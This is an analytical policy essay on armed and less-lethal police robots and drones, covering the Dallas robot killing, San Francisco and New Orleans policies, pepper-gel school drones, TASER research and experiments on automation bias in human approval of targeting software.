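Legal commentators mostly thought the killing was constitutional. In *Was using the Dallas robot bomb legal?* (The Volokh Conspiracy), the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that police who reasonably believe they must kill someone to prevent an imminent danger of death may use either a rifle or a robot with a bomb. Hamilton (2017), in *Excessive Lethal Force*, countered that the type and magnitude of lethal force can make it unconstitutional even if the suspect is very dangerous. A bomb that might bring down part of an occupied building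 would be an obvious candidate for such unconstitutional force.

Volokh assumes that the killing was necessary, so his argument doesn't settle the dispute about timing. Wanebo (2019) found the Dallas officers' actions reasonable, but thought American law was poorly suited to judging force that is not a split-second decision. A team that spends 20 minutes designing a weapon and then drives it slowly down a hallway has a weak claim to the allowance courts make for officers who must react instantly.

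### San Francisco's two votes

In 2022 San Francisco's police proposed a written policy for the kind of decision that Dallas police had improvised. Oakland's police had proposed a similar plan in October and dropped it within a week, after a public outcry. According to EFF (2022), the San Francisco draft allowed robots at arrests, warrant searches and "critical incidents". Police could use them to kill if the risk of death to the public or officers was "imminent and outweighs any other force option available to SFPD".

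This wording is muddled, because a risk cannot outweigh an option. The drafters presumably meant that a robot had to be better than the alternatives, but police could then choose it because it was safest for them, even if less force would have worked. A requirement that no lesser force could prevent the death would have been clearer. The draft also counted danger to officers whether or not they could move out of range.

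The city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy on 29 November, after adding a requirement that one of a few senior officers authorise any lethal use. A week later, after protests, the supervisors reversed their decision, barred the police from killing with robots and sent the question back to a committee. In *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict*, Blanchard (2023) described the proposal as still under review. The supervisors must review the city's policy on military equipment every year, so the ban may have changed since then.

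Blanchard points out that much of the press confused San Francisco's police robots with autonomous weapons. Wired reported that they would use lethal force without human intervention, but he found no evidence for this. They were bomb-disposal robots that people drove by remote control, so a law against autonomous weapons would not have affected the city's policy.

He also argues that the debate on autonomous weapons treats killing as the standard case of harm and so neglects others, such as the loss of "freedom from domination". People can lose that freedom when someone has power over them that they cannot check, even if that person never uses it. For example, under the San Francisco draft, police could have brought an armed robot to an ordinary arrest without ever firing it. A rule on armed robots should therefore limit where police may take them as well as when police may fire them.

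### An operator whose own life is not at risk

Police officers may use lethal force to save a life, including their own. In the United States, officers who have shot an unarmed person often explain that they thought the person was reaching for a gun. An officer who operates a robot from another room cannot give that explanation, because the person can only shoot the robot. The operator can wait to see whether the person is holding a gun or a phone, and give them time to put it down.

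The main argument for a stricter rule on remote killing is that distance removes one of the grounds for lethal force, self-defence, and makes the others harder to satisfy because officers have more time to try something else. In a 2016 article on autonomous weapons in domestic policing, Heyns reached the related conclusion that when technology gives officers more control over force, the law should hold them to a higher standard in using it.

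There is some evidence that officers who are better protected use less force. Enemark cites Northern Ireland, where police used force far less after receiving full-length shields and fireproof overalls. He suggests that a remote operator, who has no reason to act out of fear, might likewise be slower to shoot.

He also gives reasons to doubt it. A camera shows less than an officer would notice in the room, so the operator may misread someone's manner. The robot cannot hold a person's arm or handcuff them. If commanders keep everyone at a distance, nobody is there to accept a surrender. Police might then use whatever weapon the robot carries when an officer on the spot would have needed only his hands.

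Removing the operator from danger does not remove everyone else from it. In Dallas, Borchardt was steering the robot from cover, but other officers had to stay close enough to stop Johnson from escaping, so defending them was still a possible ground for killing him.

The no-self-defence argument therefore does not rule out every killing by robot, but it does mean that police should have to say whom they are protecting and explain why they can't move that person out of danger. Citing a risk to officers is sufficient only if those officers had to be there.

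### Gunmen with victims in reach

The case for allowing lethal robots is much stronger when a gunman is attacking people who cannot get away. Enemark's example is a lone sniper firing on a crowd from a tall building. If there are no bystanders near him, sending up an armed drone would probably be necessary and proportionate. Police would have no reason to wait, since more people could die with each minute of delay, and they would have no duty to send an officer up the stairs under fire first.

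In May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. He died 77 minutes after the first officers arrived. Officers held back partly because they feared his rifle, and police might have sent in a robot sooner. But the officers had enough people and guns to go in themselves, and they should have done so. The delay was a failure of command, and the same commanders would have had to order the robot in.

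A bomb like the one in Dallas would also have been useless at Uvalde, because the gunman was in classrooms with children. Hostage situations raise the same problem, since a robot would need a weapon accurate enough to hit one person among several, and its operator would need a clear view. Enemark thinks an officer on the scene can often judge such a situation better, and can negotiate with the hostage-taker and accept his surrender. Shooting downwards from a drone might reduce the chance that a bullet passes through the gunman into someone behind him, but the bullet could also ricochet off a hard floor.

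### Sinclair's human partner

Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, proposes that the more lethal a weapon is, the less autonomy it should have. He would allow remotely operated and semi-autonomous robots to use deadly force on patrol if they worked alongside a human partner. He argues that fully autonomous police robots should not carry weapons designed only to kill.

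Having a partner at the scene answers several of Enemark's objections. The partner can see and hear what the camera misses, speak to the suspect and arrest him if he surrenders. Sinclair's condition is therefore more useful than a rule that only requires an operator, who might be across the city.

Yet sending a partner with the robot also puts a life back at risk. If the suspect attacks the partner, the robot may have grounds to kill that it would not have had alone. This undoes part of the benefit of using a robot. A force that adopted Sinclair's rule would need to keep the partner behind cover where possible, and should not be able to create grounds for lethal force by needlessly placing an officer in the open.

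Sinclair would also impose strict liability for lethal errors by autonomous police devices. A victim's family would not have to prove that anyone was careless, which would help because they would struggle to show which programmer or officer was at fault. Strict liability would do less to prevent deaths if the city paid the compensation and the police budget was unaffected.

### The UN committee and Human Rights Watch on autonomous weapons

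So far the robots have had a human in the loop. The UN Human Rights Committee, an expert body that interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has addressed weapons without one in two general comments, and Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) quotes both. General comments are the committee's authoritative reading of the treaty, which binds the states that have joined it, but the comments themselves are not binding.

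In General Comment 36, on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions. It wrote that such weapons "should not be developed and put into operation", in war or in peace, unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life. Because this prohibition is conditional, a government could claim to have tested its weapon thoroughly and argue that it had met the condition. The passage also covers weapons not labelled "lethal", but because it rests on the right to life, it offers little protection against a weapon that hurts people without killing them.

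General Comment 37, on peaceful assembly, contains an absolute prohibition with a narrower scope. Police "must never" use fully autonomous weapons for law enforcement during an assembly. The comment describes these as weapons "where lethal force can be used against assembly participants without meaningful human intervention" after deployment. The prohibition therefore does not cover a robot that chooses its own targets in a siege like the one in Dallas. It also does not clearly cover one that fires tear gas at a march, unless the gas counts as lethal force.

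Heyns and Maina Kiai, then the UN rapporteur on peaceful assembly, went further in a joint report in February 2016. They wanted officers at assemblies to "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". This wording covers every kind of force, which makes it a better choice than the wording of General Comment 37 for drafters who want to protect protesters from stun weapons and gas.

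In 2014, Human Rights Watch published what it called the first detailed report on autonomous weapons in law enforcement. Its 2025 report argues that these weapons would fail the tests for lawful police force because software would miss signs of a person's intentions, could not weigh how much force a threat justifies, and could not persuade someone to surrender. People might also behave differently when facing a machine. Someone who does not know how to surrender to a robot may panic, and the robot may treat the panic as a threat.

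Several of these objections are predictions about technology, and some may prove wrong. Programs can already hold a persuasive conversation, though persuading an armed man to leave a building is much harder. Human Rights Watch says its objection based on human dignity would remain even if the software improved. It wants a treaty that covers policing as well as war and bans autonomous weapons that target people. Unlike the rule in General Comment 37, the ban would apply whether or not the force was lethal.

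### Three possible standards

A legislature or police department could ban killing by robot, allow it by remote operation with a commander's approval, or allow a weapon to fire by itself while an officer supervises.

| | Ban on robotic killing | Remote operation with approval | Supervised autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to kill? | An officer using an ordinary weapon | A commander and a remote operator | Software, unless an officer stops it |
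| What happens in a case like Dallas? | Police wait or find another way | Police may use the robot if the commander finds it necessary | Software judges whether the man is still a threat |
| What happens if a sniper is firing on a crowd? | Police need a marksman or must storm the building | Police may use the robot once they have approval | The weapon may fire as soon as it identifies him |

A ban on lethal police robots is right if police hardly ever need one to save a life, and if having one makes them more likely to kill people they could have waited out. The Dallas killing seems to be the only time American police have killed someone with a robot, which suggests that the need is rare and that one killing did not lead to many others. However, few forces have had formal permission to use robots this way.

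One case suggests that police may be tempted to use robots for potentially lethal force, though it doesn't establish a pattern. Wood (2021), in *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*, describes how police in Dixmont, Maine, sent a robot with an explosive to the home of a man in a mental-health crisis after he fired at their armoured vehicle. The explosion brought down the house, but the man survived. Supporters of a ban also have to accept that an officer may occasionally die doing something a robot could have done.

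Supervised autonomy would be right only if software recognised both an attack and a surrender at least as well as a remote operator does, the time saved mattered, and the supervisor had long enough to stop a mistake. The time saved is probably small. Axon wanted its school drones to stop a gunman within 60 seconds. If an operator took three of those seconds to approve the shot, removing approval would shorten the response by only 5 per cent. A gunman can fire several rounds in three seconds, so the delay can do harm, but a department could save more time by placing the drones closer or letting them fly themselves to the scene.

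Mistakes are also likely in these emergencies. Mark Hughes was lawfully carrying a rifle at the Dallas march, and police published his photograph as a suspect, though he had nothing to do with the attack. Officers also believed at first that they faced several snipers. A weapon that targeted people with rifles might have killed Hughes before a supervisor had identified him.

Remote operation with approval is the right level of control if commanders are stricter about lethal force than frightened officers, if the operator can see well enough to recognise a surrender, and if approval can come quickly. Approval alone achieves little. Dallas police had a remote operator and the chief's consent, but there are still doubts about whether lethal force was necessary.

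This is still the best of the three standards, provided the rule specifies what the commander must decide: that someone is in immediate danger, that police cannot move that person to safety, and that nothing short of lethal force is likely to work. During an active shooting, the commander could approve the robot's use in advance, but the approval should lapse when the gunman stops shooting and no longer threatens anyone within reach. A police force whose operators cannot see or hear well enough to notice a surrender should not have lethal robots.

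## Setting human control for less-lethal force by police

A police robot that can kill needs an operator who can see the target and a commander who has determined that no lesser force will save a life. It is unclear whether a robot carrying pepper spray needs both, or either. This question already matters in the United States, where the armed drones closest to regular use carry pepper gel. They are kept in boxes in school buildings, and a private company flies them.

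### Pepper-gel drones in American schools

Mithril Defense of Austin, Texas, has a drone system for schools called Campus Guardian Angel. When a teacher sees an attacker and presses a panic button, a pilot in Austin launches the nearest drones and looks for the attacker through the drones' cameras and the school's. Deltona High School in Florida was the first to install the system, according to Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* The company aims to launch the drones within five seconds of an alert, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60.

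A company official explained in Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) that the pilot's next step depends on what the attacker is doing. If a child is walking down a corridor with a gun, the pilot can talk to him by radio and try to persuade him to put it down. If he is shooting people, the pilot sprays him with pepper gel or flies the drone into him.

Ramming is the more dangerous of these two kinds of force. A two-pound drone flying at 60 miles an hour, its top speed according to Police1, carries about 330 joules, nearly three times the energy of a baseball thrown at 90 miles an hour. The drone is plastic and may crumple, but a blow to a child's head could plausibly kill. A rule should set separate conditions for the gel and the ramming, even though the manufacturer calls the whole aircraft non-lethal.

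A human pilot decides on each use of force, and the company says artificial intelligence does not operate the drones. The pilots are company employees. Some are as young as 18, according to Jacobs in *Florida school to deploy security drones designed to stop school shooters mid-attack*. Justin Marston, the chief executive, has said the company will ask local police for permission to use force but will not wait for it in an emergency. The drones are meant for emergencies, so this exception covers nearly every case in which they would be used.

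Nobody else clearly holds the authority either. Florida's legislature paid for the trial programme, and sheriff's deputies train with the drone pilots at Deltona. But Broward County's school district, which has one of the three Florida schools in the programme, told reporters that it had not authorised any particular drone capability, including pepper spray.

The company's accounts of when it would use force also differ. Jacobs writes that its leaders told reporters the drones would activate only against active shooters. In The Spokesman-Review's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*, however, Marston said the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could respond if one of the students pulled a knife. A pilot who has been watching for ten seconds would then have to work out whether a boy with a knife is about to stab someone or pulled it because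 three other boys were beating him.

Mithril first tested the drones in 2024 in an abandoned school and has since run exercises with police. In a demonstration in October 2026, two drones circled a dummy while an officer entered the room. No drone has been used against a real gunman, and the press accounts give no figures on how often pilots in these trials pursued the wrong person. Curtis Lavarello, a school-security consultant, worries that a pilot might mistake a fleeing student or an armed police officer for the attacker, especially after a false alarm. Marston accepts that bystanders could be hurt.

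Florida plans to judge the programme by counting violent incidents, measuring response times and asking students, parents and staff whether they feel safer. These measures are unlikely to show whether the drones stop gunmen, because school shootings are rare. The Washington Post has counted 435 since 1999, or about 16 a year, in a country with roughly 130,000 schools. At that rate, nine average schools would together have one shooting about every 900 years. Using a much broader count of 233 incidents involving firearms at schools in 2025, they would have one incident about every 60 years. Most evidence about the drones in the next few years will therefore come from drills and false alarms, so the state should record every launch and every time a pilot identifies the wrong person.

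### New Orleans and Skydio

In June 2026 the New Orleans Police Department published a manual, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones)* (2026), that allowed armed drones with the superintendent's prior written approval. The 2024 manual had banned weapons of any kind on drones, according to 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*. Eye on Surveillance, a local activist group, alerted city council members, and a third version, dated 1 July, restored the ban. The department described the June text as an early draft and said it would not arm drones.

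The draft shows that a senior official's approval achieves little by itself. It required approval to arm a drone but set no conditions for firing the weapon. It did not distinguish guns from pepper spray, and it did not specify what threat a person had to pose or who could fire. One approval could have covered a single siege or every drone in the fleet for a year.

The draft barred officers from using drones to deploy "specialized weapons" against people at protests and other special events. But another paragraph allowed officers to depart from the manual's procedures in an emergency or with the approval of the captain overseeing the operation. Read literally, that paragraph would have let the captain lift the protest rule on the day of the protest.

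Anyone checking such decisions later would depend on the department's records. Opponents of the drone programme told a council committee that 93.1 per cent of more than 1,000 department flight records lacked details of the incident, according to Axios' *NOPD releases drone use map amid calls for program suspension* (2026). A few weeks earlier, the full council had voted to require quarterly reports on drone flights. Kasakove (2026) reports that the July manual dropped a quarterly review by the department's standards bureau.

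New Orleans buys some of its drones from Skydio, which promised in 2020 not to put weapons on its drones and to oppose "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". In a June 2026 interview, described in DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026), Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, distanced himself from the promise not to arm drones and confirmed that the US Army had experimented with dropping grenades from them. He argued that forbidding such uses handicaps only responsible buyers, because terrorists ignore terms of service, and that the people risking their lives should decide how to use the equipment.

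Bry was talking about the military, and his reasons are weaker for police. A city police force is not in an arms race with buyers who ignore terms of service, and an officer flying a drone from a desk is not risking his life. Bry did not withdraw the second half of the promise, but it covers only weapons that are both autonomous and lethal, so it would not apply to a remotely controlled drone that sprays a crowd.

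By February 2026, more than 1,000 public-safety agencies had federal permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, according to Truthout's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*. Federal aviation rules restrict drones that carry dangerous weapons, but if those rules loosened, a department could equip its camera drones with pepper spray by adding a small payload and changing one sentence of its manual.

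### Tear-gas drones and the Hebron guns

Elsewhere, security forces have already used less-lethal drones on crowds. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza fence in 2018. Police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same in February 2024 to farmers marching towards Delhi, some of whom flew kites to try to bring the drones down. In 2014 a South African company, Desert Wolf, announced that a private buyer, a mining firm, had ordered 25 of the drones it marketed for crowd control, which fire pepper balls and paintballs.

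People operated these drones, so a rule requiring a human in the loop would have permitted them all. But an operator using tear gas chooses where the gas lands and cannot control who breathes it. Gas fired from the street usually reaches the front of a crowd first, where people can see the police and may have heard a warning. A drone can drop gas in the middle of the crowd, on people who have heard no warning and cannot easily get out. The operator may have a better view than the officers on the ground and still be unable to limit the gas to people who have done something wrong.

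The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported in 2022 that the army had installed a remotely operated weapon system above a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. It can fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, and its software can lock on to a target. The army described it as a trial of crowd-dispersal equipment, and the manufacturer, Smart Shooter, says that a person has to select the target. Although the operators are soldiers, law-enforcement rules should apply when they disperse a crowd of civilians.

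Locking on allows a delay between the operator's choice of target and the shot. A man may be throwing a stone when the operator marks him, and three seconds later he may be walking away with his hands up while the gun still follows him. The decision to target him is only useful if the operator makes it again at the moment of firing.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon wrote perhaps the strictest rule of any company in this business on who may fire. Its 2022 plan for the TASER drone required an accountable human operator for every shot and limited police to non-deadly force. Operators who were not in immediate danger would have a duty to de-escalate and use the minimum force necessary. Police forces would have to publish their policies in advance, and an oversight committee would review a recording of every use.

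Axon had earlier proposed a more cautious plan, a small trial in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The company's ethics board advised against it by eight votes to four. Then, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced that it would develop drones for schools. The nine board members who then resigned wrote that they had not expected the announcement. They objected to placing armed drones in schools and public places and linking them to surveillance cameras.

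Axon paused the project at the time. The Spokesman-Review mentioned the pause in July 2026 and did not report that the project had restarted. However, Axon has since moved further into the drone business by agreeing to distribute Skydio's drones to police.

The promise that a human would fire did not persuade most of the board, because they objected mainly to where the drones would be and how readily police would come to use them. They also opposed autonomous force, and considered a human operator necessary but not sufficient.

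### The case for a lighter rule

Using pepper gel by mistake is usually less harmful than shooting someone by mistake, because most people recover from the gel within an hour or so, while a bullet can kill. It therefore makes sense to spend less time preventing each mistake with the gel, particularly when delay leads to deaths.

Suppose a drone arrives 15 seconds after the alarm, and its pilot then needs 20 seconds to reach a police commander and explain what he sees. The call more than doubles the time before anyone tries to stop the gunman, and Marston says that most of the shooting in these attacks happens in the first 120 seconds. That delay may be worth it for a weapon that kills, but it probably isn't for pepper gel, so a pilot facing an active gunman should be able to use it without the commander's approval.

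This does not justify removing the pilot as well. He is already watching the video and only has to decide whether the person he sees is the attacker. Letting software decide would therefore save very little time, as with lethal robots.

A more ambitious argument is that less-lethal drones will replace guns. Axon's founder, Rick Smith, argued that a remotely operated drone is far safer than sending an armed person into a volatile situation. Drones could save lives on balance even if they rarely replaced guns. If, for illustration, one less-lethal use in 1,000 killed someone and half the people police shot died, drones would save lives overall by replacing more than one shooting in every 500 uses.

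In the other 499 uses, some people would otherwise have faced a baton or a police dog, and the drone may have spared them an injury. With others, an officer without a drone would have kept talking for another ten minutes. What happened when police received electroshock weapons can help estimate how many people would be in each group.

### Did electroshock weapons replace guns?

The clearest evidence that officers will use TASERs in place of guns comes from a training exercise. Sousa, Ready and Ault (2010) randomly gave TASERs to half of a group of 64 American officers and put them all through simulated encounters. The officers with TASERs were less likely to fire their guns at a suspect who posed a potentially lethal threat. So officers can substitute a TASER for a gun, at least in a simulation, where they know they can't be hurt.

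The effect is much harder to find on the street. In March 2010 Chicago began issuing TASERs to ordinary patrol officers, having previously given them only to sergeants and training officers. Ba and Grogger (2018) compared trends in force before and after the change. TASER use rose sharply. Total use of force rose at first and then returned to about its earlier level, so TASERs eventually replaced other kinds of force. Fewer officers were injured, but civilian injuries did not fall, and the study found no evidence that police fired their guns less.

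Lee and colleagues (2009) found a more alarming result in 50 Californian cities. In the first full year after a city adopted TASERs, the rate of deaths from police gunfire was 2.3 times its average over the previous five years, and the rate of sudden deaths in custody that did not involve a gun was 6.4 times its own earlier average. Both rates later returned to their earlier levels. The study had no comparison group, and cities may have bought TASERs because violence was already rising, so it does not show that the weapons caused the increases. It is still evidence against the idea that shootings fall as soon as police adopt TASERs.

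The best field evidence against strict limits on less-lethal weapons comes from Ferdik and colleagues (2014), who compared police agencies across the United States. Agencies with more permissive rules on electroshock weapons used them more and had fewer fatal shootings. If the rules caused the difference, such limits could lead to more deaths. But the agencies may also differ in training or in the kinds of crime they face, and this type of comparison cannot fully separate those influences from the effect of the rules.

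TASERs may do more to replace wrestling and batons. MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith (2009) analysed 24,380 uses of force by 12 American agencies and tracked monthly injuries in two cities before and after police there adopted the weapons. Injuries to officers and suspects fell by between 25 and 62 per cent. This conflicts with the Chicago finding on civilians, perhaps partly because studies differ on whether a dart wound counts as an injury. The fall in injuries still counts in favour of the weapons.

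Only one major field experiment has randomly assigned TASERs during real police work. For a year, Ariel and colleagues (2019) assigned a TASER-carrying officer to some City of London Police shifts and none to others. Officers carrying TASERs used force of any kind 48 per cent more often than officers on the shifts without them. Colleagues without TASERs on the same shifts as the TASER carriers used force 19 per cent more often. Members of the public assaulted officers six times on the TASER shifts and three times on the others, though a difference between such small numbers could easily be due to chance.

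Police fired the TASERs only twice in the year, so the additional force was mostly hands and handcuffs. The researchers suggest that the sight of a weapon makes both sides more aggressive. Or dispatchers may have sent the officers with TASERs to the more dangerous calls, which random allocation of shifts would not prevent. The experiment also cannot show whether TASERs replace guns, because most British officers do not carry guns.

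Together, these studies weakly support the claim that less-lethal weapons replace guns and moderately support the claim that they replace other painful force. The Chicago and London results also suggest that total force can rise, at least for a time. But all of the studies concern handheld weapons, and drones differ in ways that could make the results better or worse.

A drone might replace more shootings than an officer's TASER does, because a failed shot does not endanger the drone's operator. The radio documentary unit APM Reports found in 2019 that more than 250 fatal police shootings over three years had followed a TASER that did not stop the suspect. An officer three metres from a man with a knife may have to draw a gun if the darts miss. A drone pilot can back the drone away and try again, as long as the man cannot reach anyone else.

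The same safety could also lead police to use force more often. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told Jacobs that when force is easy, remote and free of risk, "it's going to be overused". Matthew Guariglia of the EFF similarly argued to 404 Media that officers already use force readily against people standing in front of them, and that pressing a button would remove the physical and emotional effort. No study has tested either prediction on armed drones, because police have hardly used any.

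A police force that wants a lighter rule because the drone will save people from being shot could allow its use only where an officer would otherwise be entitled to shoot. Each use could then replace a shooting, and it would be much harder for the weapon to spread to minor disputes. This is roughly the limited trial that Axon's board rejected, though it is a better proposal than the one Axon announced.

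### The case for equal or stricter control

Police tend to find new uses for equipment once they own it. The EFF gives the example of cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a phone mast to locate phones. They were first used on foreign battlefields. American police acquired them as a tool against terrorism, but also used them to help catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food. New York police turned a loudspeaker built for long-range warnings on protesters, and the city paid to settle the resulting lawsuit.

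Unarmed drones may be following the same path. Bry describes a Skydio drone as a kind of flying body camera that goes to a particular emergency. But the editor of DroneXL watched New York police keep Skydio drones over a protest, bringing them down only to change the batteries. This is one observer's account of one city, and the drones carried only cameras, but it suggests that police would also keep armed drones over protests when there is no gunman.

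If less-lethal drones spread in this way, police will increasingly send them to deal with people who pose little danger, which makes the decision to use force harder. When a man is firing a rifle in a school corridor, the pilot mainly has to be sure of targeting the right man, but when a man refuses to get off a bus, the officer has to decide whether any force is justified at all. The man may be deaf, drunk, frightened or slow to move. Each use of a less harmful weapon can therefore require more judgment, because police use it in cases where the justification is weaker.

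The danger also depends on the person's age and health. Pepper gel that is merely painful to a healthy adult may be dangerous to a child with asthma. A human operator will sometimes miss this but can ask a teacher who the child is or notice an inhaler on the floor, while software can act only on the signs its makers anticipated.

Surrender is also harder to recognise after the first use of force. A man with gel in his eyes cannot see the drone or the door. He will probably put his hands to his face and stumble, possibly towards the officers telling him to lie down. A program that stops only when it detects raised hands would spray him again. An angry officer would do the same, but a court could punish the officer and could not punish the program.

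Supporters of lighter control are right that these are reasons for good software and cautious rules about when to use the weapon, and that officers get such cases wrong every day. A well-designed program might one day spray fewer people by mistake than they do. But nobody can call back pepper gel, so a human on the loop would protect people only if he could veto the use beforehand, and if he has time to do that, he generally has time to approve it.

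### Who fires, and whether to arm the device at all

Many objections to armed police drones apply even when a person must fire the weapon. A hacker might seize the drone, and its camera shows less than an officer would see in the room. People may stay away from a protest if a drone overhead carries pepper spray, whether or not anyone fires it. Requiring a person to fire the weapon does address other problems, such as software that mistakes a phone for a gun or a shooting that no individual decided on.

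The main positions give different answers to the two questions.

| Position | May the device carry a less-lethal weapon? | Who may decide to fire? |
|---|---|---|
| EFF | No | Nobody |
| Amnesty International | Its principle on human decisions leaves this open | A person |
| Axon, 2022 | Yes | An authorised remote operator |
| Mithril Defense | Yes | A company pilot |
| Sinclair | Yes | The device, if it works with a human partner |

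Amnesty International holds that only a person may decide to use force, whether lethal or less lethal. It argues that lawful policing depends on assessing a particular threat and trying to defuse it, and it does not trust a machine to do either. This principle would forbid a robot that picks its own targets for an electric shock. By itself, it would allow the school drones and the tear-gas drones in Haryana, since people fired them.

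The EFF wants a complete ban on arming police robots and drones, including those under remote control, and accepts that this will sometimes rule out a use that seems reasonable. It argues that taking a technology away from police is far harder than stopping them from buying it. Guariglia (2026), in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, warned that little time remains to act. A ban would harm people such as a suicidal man with a knife, alone in his garden, whom officers might shoot if he walked towards them. A pilot could instead keep a drone near him for an hour and spray him only if he tried to reach someone.

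Sinclair takes the most permissive view of autonomy. He would allow a weapon more autonomy the less lethal it is, so he accepts less-lethal force from autonomous devices that work with a human. His best example is an officer who is on the ground with a suspect's hands around his throat and cannot reach a radio or a button. A robot beside them could shock the suspect at once.

But two people grappling are among the hardest targets to tell apart, and a dart that hits the officer could leave him helpless. A colleague watching through the robot's camera could fire almost as quickly and would know which one wore the uniform. Sinclair's proposal has an advantage only if no colleague is watching or the link has failed, and a police force can prevent most such cases by sending out armed robots only with an operator.

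Amnesty has the stronger argument about who should fire. A human should approve each use of less-lethal force against a person, including each repeated spray or shock, while watching what that person is doing. The rule can be less strict than the one for lethal robots in one respect: the operator should not need a commander's approval when someone faces an immediate risk of death or serious injury.

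It is less clear whether police should arm the devices at all. There is little evidence that less-lethal weapons replace guns, so a city that keeps its drones unarmed is probably not giving up much. A city that wants to try armed drones should use them only against people who pose an immediate threat to life, publish every use, and stop if shootings do not fall. Most cities have few shootings a year, so several might have to work together to find out whether the drones reduce them.

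Dropping tear gas on a crowd does not meet those terms, because most of the people below will pose no threat to anyone. A police force that can lawfully use gas from the ground would need a separate justification for dropping it from the air, and the commander would have to know who was below and whether they could leave.

The same conditions should apply to a company hired by a school or shopping centre. Mithril is already developing its system for workplaces and places of worship. In the United States, the constitutional limits on police use of force bind a private pilot only if a court treats him as acting for the state. That may be uncertain when the pilot works in Austin and the child he sprays is in Florida. The contract should therefore name the public official who authorises the pilot to use force, and that official should be able to withdraw the authorisation.

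## Checking that a person really makes the decision

A law can require a person to approve every use of force, and an army or police force can comply by having an operator press a button whenever the software proposes a target. The operator may have no time to examine the target, no useful information about it, or no reason to expect a mistake. Anyone checking whether the approval is meaningful has to ask whether the operator would have stopped a bad recommendation.

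### How an approval becomes empty

In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) examined air-defence systems, drones such as the Harpy, and software that proposes targets. People remained in or on the loop in most of them, but had lost much of their ability to judge. Air-defence operators, for example, often have only a couple of seconds to decide. That may be enough time to stop an obvious mistake, but not to look for evidence the system overlooked.

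More time does not help if the screen shows only a red box marked "hostile", because the operator can only agree or guess. Workload matters too. Bode describes operators who have nothing useful to do until they suddenly have to act very quickly. Other operators have too much to do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 American soldiers using the Maven Smart System, which helps find targets, matched a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. If the 20 handle as many targets, each person handles about a hundred times as many and has less time to think about each one. This doesn't prove that anyone approves carelessly, because the software does most of the searching.

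Even when operators have time to review a recommendation, they can approve it out of habit without really making a decision. After 500 good recommendations, an operator can reasonably expect the next one to be good. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to the system's identification errors and partly to an established practice of leaving it on its automated settings.

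Outsiders often cannot tell how carefully people reviewed a target. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers had spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom the army's Lavender software marked as a militant. Kahn and colleagues think such reports were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Timestamped records of the approvals could settle much of the dispute, but the army has not published them.

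### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is too much trust in a machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn tested for it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

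People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, those with the least background in AI switched about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with some background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more likely to defer to an algorithm than no knowledge at all. These figures don't measure mistakes, because they include switches to correct answers as well as to wrong ones.

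Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer in an estimated 8 per cent of trials and the public in about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

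This is encouraging for armies, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The cadets took part three years after the public, and they were students with no lives at stake. The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

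Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found a much larger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians, and then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants in the laboratory reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. Online participants did so in 67 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent.

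The task probably explains part of the difference from the cadets. In an easy round, a cadet who doubted the advice could compare the aircraft with a guide, but Holbrook and colleagues had removed the symbol their participants needed to see. Their experiment applies best to an operator who glimpsed someone on video and must trust either memory or software, and poorly to a planned strike with hours of footage. They say they weren't modelling real targeting.

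Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to decide whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. The team, which included a researcher from Britain's defence laboratory, gave them guidance that was deliberately wrong for half the faces. Participants agreed with the guidance in about 30 of 40 cases when it was right and 17 of 40 when it was wrong, whether they thought it came from AI or from people. People in an earlier study who had no guidance got 67 per cent right, which equates to about 13 errors in 40, so the wrong guidance probably added about four errors.

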